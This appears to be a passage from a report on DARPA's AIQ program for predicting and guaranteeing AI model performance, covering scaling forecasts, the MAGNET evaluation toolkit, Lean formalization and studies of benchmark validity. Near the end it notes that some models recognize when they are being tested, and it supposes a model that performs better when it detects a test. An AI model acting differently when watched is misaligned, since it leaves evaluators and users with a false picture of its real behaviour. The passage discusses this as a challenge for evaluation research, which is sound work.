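In this formula, *C* is the base-10 logarithm of the computing used in training, not the complexity term from the last section. *F* is a floor, and *L* and *A* set the bottom and top of the S. Because the formula adds the *C* and *H* terms, the ratio of *β₂* to *β₁* gives the number of tenfold increases in computing that would have the same effect as raising *H* by 1. If *β₁* is 2 and *β₂* is 4, a hint of 0.5 has the same effect as a tenfold increase in computing, so a small model with that hint performs roughly as a model trained with ten times the computing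 would without one. To make a forecast, the researchers set *H* to zero and *C* to the size they care about.

The best test was on Delphi, a series of open models that differ mainly in scale. Van Adrichem and colleagues used the teacher method, and only models trained with up to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with 1,000 times as many. The larger model scored 25.9 percent, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. An error of 3 points would meet DARPA's 5 percent target if the target is in percentage points, but not if it is relative to the score, because 3 is almost 12 percent of 25.9.

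The simpler hints also worked on other families of models. Given only the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, the ordinary method predicted the 32-billion-parameter version would score nearly 100 percent on AIME, a high-school math competition. It actually scored 12 percent, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points. Across all the families and tests, the median error with hints was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary method.

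This is a pattern fitted to classes of problems, and no theorem supports it. The method does not give the probability that the next forecast will be badly wrong. It also needs a worked solution for every question. The Delphi results depended on training several copies of the smaller models from different random starting points. With a single copy at each size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Delphi was also the only one of the five families designed for studying scale.

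A second use of hints is closer to the test DARPA planned for natural classes, which was to choose the best model for a type of problem. The group tried to rank seven models that all scored between 0.06 and 0.81 percent on AIME. One attempt per problem with hints ranked them about as accurately as five attempts without hints. Choosing a model would then take fewer attempts, but a tester would still have to run every model.

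### Theories of simplified networks

Pehlevan's group at Harvard works on the theory of scaling. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) is about a task where a model must work out a numerical rule from examples in its prompt. For example, given the pairs (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 7), it should answer 9 for the input 4. The theory covers how performance depends on the model's depth and width, the examples it gets and how long it trains. Pehlevan also acknowledges AIQ in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (2025), which is about how very simple networks learn to add up their inputs over time.

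Montúfar's AIQ grant supported work on *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026). Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach a particular solution when many fit the data equally well. Suppose a model predicts *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂*, and its only training example has inputs (2, 1) and answer 2. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts with both weights at zero and ends at (0.8, 0.4). The weights (1, 0) fit just as well but ignore the second input. On the new input (0, 1), the first pair predicts 0.4 and the second predicts 0. Mirror flow is a family of training methods that includes an idealized form of gradient descent, and some of these methods tend to produce sparse solutions like (1, 0).

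Generalization depends on which solution training finds, so this research bears on AIQ's third level, natural classes. It is still far from a guarantee about a commercial model. In a homogeneous network, multiplying every parameter by the same number multiplies the output by a power of that number, but an ordinary transformer lacks this property because of the shortcuts between its layers.

### Whether tokens form a smooth surface

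Some of the mathematics that DARPA suggested, such as limits on curvature, makes sense only if a model's inputs lie on a smooth surface. Michael Robinson and colleagues have been checking whether they do. One coauthor works at Galois, a company developing ways to evaluate generative AI by measuring its internal geometry. Galois' *Testing GAI* describes that project but doesn't mention DARPA or AIQ, so the project's connection to the program is unconfirmed.

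A language model stores each token as a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Llemma-7B, an open model for math, has 32,016 tokens in 4,096 dimensions. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024) argues that such points lie on a stratified manifold, which can have pieces of different dimensions, like a sheet of paper with a string glued to it. Researchers often assume that they lie on a manifold, a surface that looks flat close up, like the surface of the Earth. One way to tell the difference is to count the points within some distance of a given point. Doubling the distance doubles the count on the string and quadruples it on the sheet, but changes it by some other factor where the two meet.

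*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) applies a statistical test to the tokens of several open models, including Llemma, Mistral and Pythia, and lists those where the manifold assumption failed. The lists include ordinary words such as "Georgia" and "reckless", with p-values below 0.001, although testing tens of thousands of tokens will produce some values that low by chance. This is a limit at the level of specific problems, because a proof that assumes a smooth surface may not cover a prompt that contains one of these words.

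Outsiders normally cannot see where a commercial model places its tokens. According to *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025), they can still recover the shape of the token space by giving the model structured prompts and studying its responses. The method recovers the shape only up to stretching and bending, so it shows how the pieces connect but not the distances between them, which a Lipschitz guarantee needs.

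## Testing the theories on real models, 2025 to 2026

Each of these theories depends on assumptions that may not hold for real models. In AIQ, Kitware is mainly responsible for testing whether they do, and it is building a toolkit called MAGNET for this purpose. MAGNET is meant to test whether a theorist's claim about a model's performance is correct, whereas an ordinary benchmark measures the performance itself.

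### How MAGNET tests a claim

A theory team states a claim and the assumptions behind it. Researchers write both into an evaluation card, along with an experiment that could prove the claim wrong. The toolkit then runs the experiment on real models and compares the results with the prediction. Kitware calls the card a "contract" between developers and evaluators, and it keeps theorists from explaining away a bad result later by adding a condition.

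Here is what a card might look like for the forecasts that van Adrichem and colleagues made with hints. The results are real, but Kitware did not make the card.

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The forecast of a larger model's GSM8K score will be within 5 percentage points |
| Assumptions | The models differ mainly in scale, and there are several training runs at each small size |
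| Experiment | Fit the curve to small Delphi models, then forecast one trained with 1,000 times the computing |
| Result | The larger model scored 25.9 percent, and the forecast was within 3 points |
| Verdict | Upheld |

Forecasts from a single training run at each size were much less accurate, so a card that left out the assumption about training runs could have ended in a refutation.

Probabilistic guarantees are harder to test. Suppose a theorem guarantees that a model's score will fall within 5 points of the prediction with 95 percent probability, and Kitware tests it on 20 models. If the guarantee holds, Kitware should expect about one miss, and would see four or more only 1.6 percent of the time. Four misses would therefore be strong evidence against the guarantee.

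Twenty passes in a row would not be enough to confirm the guarantee. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, twice what the theorem allows, there would still be a 12 percent chance of 20 passes in a row. Kitware would need 59 passes in a row to say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 5 percent. Those 59 models would also have to be independent, but many open models are altered versions of Llama or Mistral.

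The choice of questions can also make a verdict misleading. Kitware plans to generate unusually hard questions for its tests. If a theorem assumes that questions come at random from some source, a model's failure on questions designed to be hard doesn't refute the theorem, but it shows that the guarantee won't help users who ask such questions, which may be more important.

### From prototype to open-source toolkit

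MAGNET was mostly a plan in December 2025, when Kitware presented it as a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The accompanying paper, *MAGNET*, offered an "early-stage vision" of a toolkit "still in the prototype phase". DepScope, a site that tracks software packages, lists a single version of *aiq-magnet*, numbered 0.0.1 and last updated in October 2025.

By August 2026 Kitware was calling MAGNET "our open source system for evaluating guarantees on frontier model capabilities". Its product page, *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance*, describes the toolkit as still in development. Kitware doesn't seem to have published a verdict on any theory team's claim.

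MAGNET builds on HELM, Stanford's free software for testing language models. According to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, HELM provides benchmarks in a standard format and a single way to run models from different companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. MAGNET could therefore, in principle, test commercial models as well as open ones. But HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, which usually means bug fixes and few new features, so Kitware may have to add newer benchmarks itself.

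### The Seoul workshop

On July 10, 2026, some of AIQ's researchers helped run a workshop in Seoul at ICML, another of the main machine learning conferences. It was meant to bring together theorists and people who design tests. Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) describes their shared problem as the "jagged edge of intelligence," meaning that a model can do something very complex and then fail at something that looks simple. Participants discussed how to measure capabilities at different scales, what explains generalization, and how to make tests reliable.

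The workshop was one of 44 that ICML accepted from 247 proposals. Its organizers included Brian Hu of Kitware and Guido Montúfar, who does AIQ-supported research at UCLA. It accepted more than 100 papers. Much of that research would probably have happened without AIQ, but the workshop is a good sign for a program that partly aims to create a research community.

The four keynote speakers included Shafto and Cozmin Ududec, who leads the Science of Evaluation team at the UK AI Security Institute. Shafto wrote in the talk's abstract that there was "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment", and said the talk would review AIQ after one year and point out promising directions. The abstract gives no results. The forecasts with hints don't contradict Shafto's claim, because they were forecasts of benchmark scores, not of performance in deployment.

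### Translating theories into Lean

According to Kitware, Shafto's talk also covered recent work that used AI to translate theories into Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A computer checks every step of a proof and rejects it if it uses an unstated assumption.

The bound on smoothed scores shows why this is useful. If the rewordings of two questions overlap by 80 percent, their smoothed scores can differ by at most 0.2, but only if every score lies between 0 and 1. If a grader gives marks from 0 to 10, the difference could be as large as 2. A human reader may not notice that the range is missing, but the proof fails in Lean without it.

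Lean would also make MAGNET's results easier to interpret. When an experiment contradicts a theorem, the proof may be wrong, an assumption may be false for that model, or the result may be due to chance or a bug in the test. Checking the proof in Lean makes the first explanation very unlikely. The experiments are still necessary because a Lean proof can't establish that a commercial language model satisfies the assumptions.

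Shafto (2026), in *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, a set of slides from February, listed four difficulties with translating mathematics this way on a large scale:

- checking that the formal version means the same as the original
- filling in steps that human authors leave out
- making sure that the proof really proves the result
- translating formal proofs back into something people can use

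The greatest danger for AIQ is that the translation changes a theorem's meaning. If a theorist proves that a model is right at least 90 percent of the time on average over a set of questions, the AI might translate this as "at least 90 percent of the time on every question", which is a much stronger claim. Translating a theorem into a weaker claim is a harder mistake to catch, because Lean will accept any correct proof of the weaker claim. Filling in steps is also a lot of work. In one of Shafto's examples, a single theorem needed 39 definitions and lemmas (smaller results used in a proof), although the whole paper contained only 19.

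The last slides cover fields outside mathematics. Shafto thought computer science and quantum computing were well suited to formalization but behavioral science was not, because its theories are too limited to make clear what to formalize. One suggestion was to start with preregistration, in which scientists write down their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect data. Evaluation cards apply much the same idea to AI models.

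### Exponentiating Mathematics

Translation into Lean is also central to Shafto's second program, Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath). DARPA invited proposals in *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)*, dated April 30, 2025. According to the program page, DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics*, the aim is to "radically" speed up pure mathematics by building an AI co-author that can propose and prove useful abstractions. Some teams build AI that breaks problems into lemmas and translates into and out of formal languages, and others test it on professional-level mathematics.

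DARPA chose the first 13 teams on March 21, 2026. One of them, at UCLA, won $5 million over three years, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI for Math* (2026). Wei Wang, a computer scientist, leads the team, which includes the mathematician Terence Tao. They plan to build an open-source system that finds and proves lemmas, starting with partial differential equations, number theory and complexity theory. The award is larger than Kitware's maximum for testing AIQ's theories.

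Another team, at New York University, is working on translation between Lean and LaTeX, the system mathematicians use to write papers. According to NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics*, an expert needs anywhere from a day to several weeks to formalize one page. At that rate, few AIQ theorists would formalize their proofs. If expMath makes translation quick, every theory team could submit a checked proof along with its claim, though DARPA hasn't announced a plan to require this.

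### Whether the first phase has ended

AIQ's first phase has probably ended, but DARPA doesn't seem to have announced it. The first period of Kitware's contract, which seems to match the phase, ran until November 9, 2026. It is unclear whether DARPA has extended the contract or how the theory teams did against their targets. DARPA's page on AIQ has no results, but an evaluation could still appear, since the period ended less than a month ago.

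DARPA's partners in the program, NIST and the Defense Department, don't seem to have said publicly whether they use its results. In July 2026 NIST announced its own program to test volunteers' models on data the developers haven't seen, beginning with image analysis. A model can't score well on hidden data by having trained on the answers, but the test doesn't provide a theory of how the model will do on other data.

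### Predicting success on a single question

DARPA's 5 percent target applies to average scores, but someone who asks a model about warfarin wants to know whether that one answer will be right. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *PredictaBoard*, for the harder problem of predicting individual answers, and named AIQ among the research efforts it could test. They worked outside AIQ, although another DARPA grant helped fund Pacchiardi.

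The group trained simple programs, called assessors, to predict from the text of a question alone whether a particular model would answer it correctly. They combined 41 models with four ways of turning text into numbers and three kinds of classifier, which gave 492 pairs of model and assessor. The researchers trained the assessors on part of a dataset of 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and tested them on a separate part. For the 38 models with results available, they also tested the assessors on 5,761 questions from a different benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

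Most assessors did about as well as chance. One measure was how often an assessor gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 50 percent, and the best assessors scored close to 70.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also calculated how many questions a user could safely give to the model. Suppose a model gets 75 out of 100 questions right and the user can tolerate errors on 5 percent of the questions they give it. For the user to give it 60 questions, the assessor has to pick 60 that include at most 3 of the 25 the model would get wrong. An assessor that picks at random would include about 15.

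The best pairs did fairly well when the user could tolerate 20 percent errors, but this is not very impressive, since the best model was right 75 percent of the time anyway. At tolerances of 10 and 5 percent the number of usable questions fell sharply, and at stricter levels almost none were left. Results were even worse on BIG-Bench Hard. Among the most surprising cases for a version of GPT-4o, the unexpected failures were on short questions, many of which seemed easy, while the unexpected successes were on very long ones, often about law or engineering.

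These were simple assessors, and the models are now old. Someone with access to a model's internal activity might make much better predictions. But the results are a reason for caution about using Lipschitz continuity, because assessors that work from the text should have done better if questions with similar text reliably had similar scores. The evidence is indirect. Even the most similar questions in an exam may differ greatly, and a limit that fails between two exam questions could still hold between two wordings of the same question.

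### What a score means

A correct prediction of a benchmark score is only as useful as the score itself. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that testers treat benchmark results as direct measurements when the results are inferences. For example, testers who report the average score implicitly assume that every question is equally informative.

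Psychologists who design exams for people often use item response theory instead. In its simplest form, the probability that a test-taker with ability *θ* correctly answers a question of difficulty *b* is

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

A model with an ability of 1 will get 73 percent of questions right if their difficulty is 0 and 27 percent if their difficulty is 2, so the same ability can produce very different scores.

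Jo and Wilson applied four theories of capability to seven open models on eight tasks. Average scores and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. However, one Qwen model was equally accurate on two tasks but had a lower estimated ability at spotting sarcasm, the task with easier questions.

The other two theories divide ability into skills, and they gave different estimates of social reasoning from the same model answers. Under one, weak social reasoning was the only possible explanation for poor movie recommendations. The other also allowed for a lack of knowledge about the world, and its estimates of social reasoning were much higher.

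This is a problem for DARPA's idea of using a model's hidden skills to predict how it will do on a class of problems. If the estimate of a skill depends on which other skills the theorist includes, so does the prediction. But AIQ has a good way to settle such disputes, which is to predict performance on new tasks and see which theory does better. Jo and Wilson themselves accept that real-world performance is the final test.

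They also point out that most benchmarks word each question only one way, so a tester can't separate a model's ability to answer the question from the effect of the wording unless wording effects average out to zero. In the Maryland study, *Same Question, Different Answers*, rewording usually changed average scores only a little, which is somewhat reassuring. The problem is more serious for individual questions.

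Jo and Wilson's remedy is also called an Evaluation Card. On it, testers explain what a higher score means, how the tasks relate to underlying skills, which sources of variation they allowed for, and whether other theories would lead to the same conclusions. MAGNET's cards test whether a claim about a score is true. A theory team could pass that test with a precise guarantee about a score that doesn't mean much, so it would make sense to use both kinds of card.

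### Whether models have outrun the program

The open models named in the 2024 call, such as Llama and Phi-2, mostly answered one question at a time. Leading models in 2026 also work as agents, which carry out long tasks by using software and responding to the results. Some show signs of recognizing when they are being tested. A critic could reasonably say that AIQ's theorists are working on guarantees for systems people no longer use.

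Small prediction errors matter much more on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent has to get all of them right, and mistakes are independent. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete the task 37 percent of the time, but at 94 percent per step it will complete it only about 0.2 percent of the time. A prediction that is within 5 points for one step, as DARPA's target requires, is therefore little help in predicting success on the whole task. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so they may do better than this, but a theory would also have to account for those corrections.

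Hoeffding's inequality works if the model treats test questions and real ones alike, but a model may recognize that it is being tested. If it gets 94 percent right when it detects a test and 80 percent right otherwise, asking more test questions will only give a more precise estimate of its performance on tests. Jo and Wilson's framework can represent this effect because it lets a model's performance depend on context, but a tester can't measure the effect without observing the model in ordinary use.

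Neither Shafto nor the performers seem to have replied to this objection publicly. The program's design partly addresses it, since Kitware promised in 2025 to test theories on "current, full-scale AI models", which goes beyond the models in the call. Some of the mathematics also doesn't depend on a particular model. The limit on how much smoothed scores can differ holds for Phi-2 and for any later model whose behavior depends only on the wording it receives. Theories about the internal workings of simplified networks are more likely to become outdated.

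Researchers outside AIQ have suggested ways to extend such work to agents. Pacchiardi and colleagues say an assessor in their framework could predict whether an agent will succeed. Jo and Wilson propose measuring how much computing an agent uses on each task, since agents can reason longer about hard ones. Neither group tested its proposal on agents.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had the same problem with Safeguarded AI, its own program on mathematical guarantees. ARIA acknowledged that frontier AI had advanced faster than it expected, and moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to building tools. DARPA hasn't announced a comparable change to AIQ, but it has joined NIST's AI center and the National Science Foundation in a newer effort, AI Forge. DARPA (2026) says AI Forge will give university researchers access to frontier models and the computing to study them.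 AIQ's theorists could use that access to test their results on current systems, but it isn't clear whether any of them will get it.
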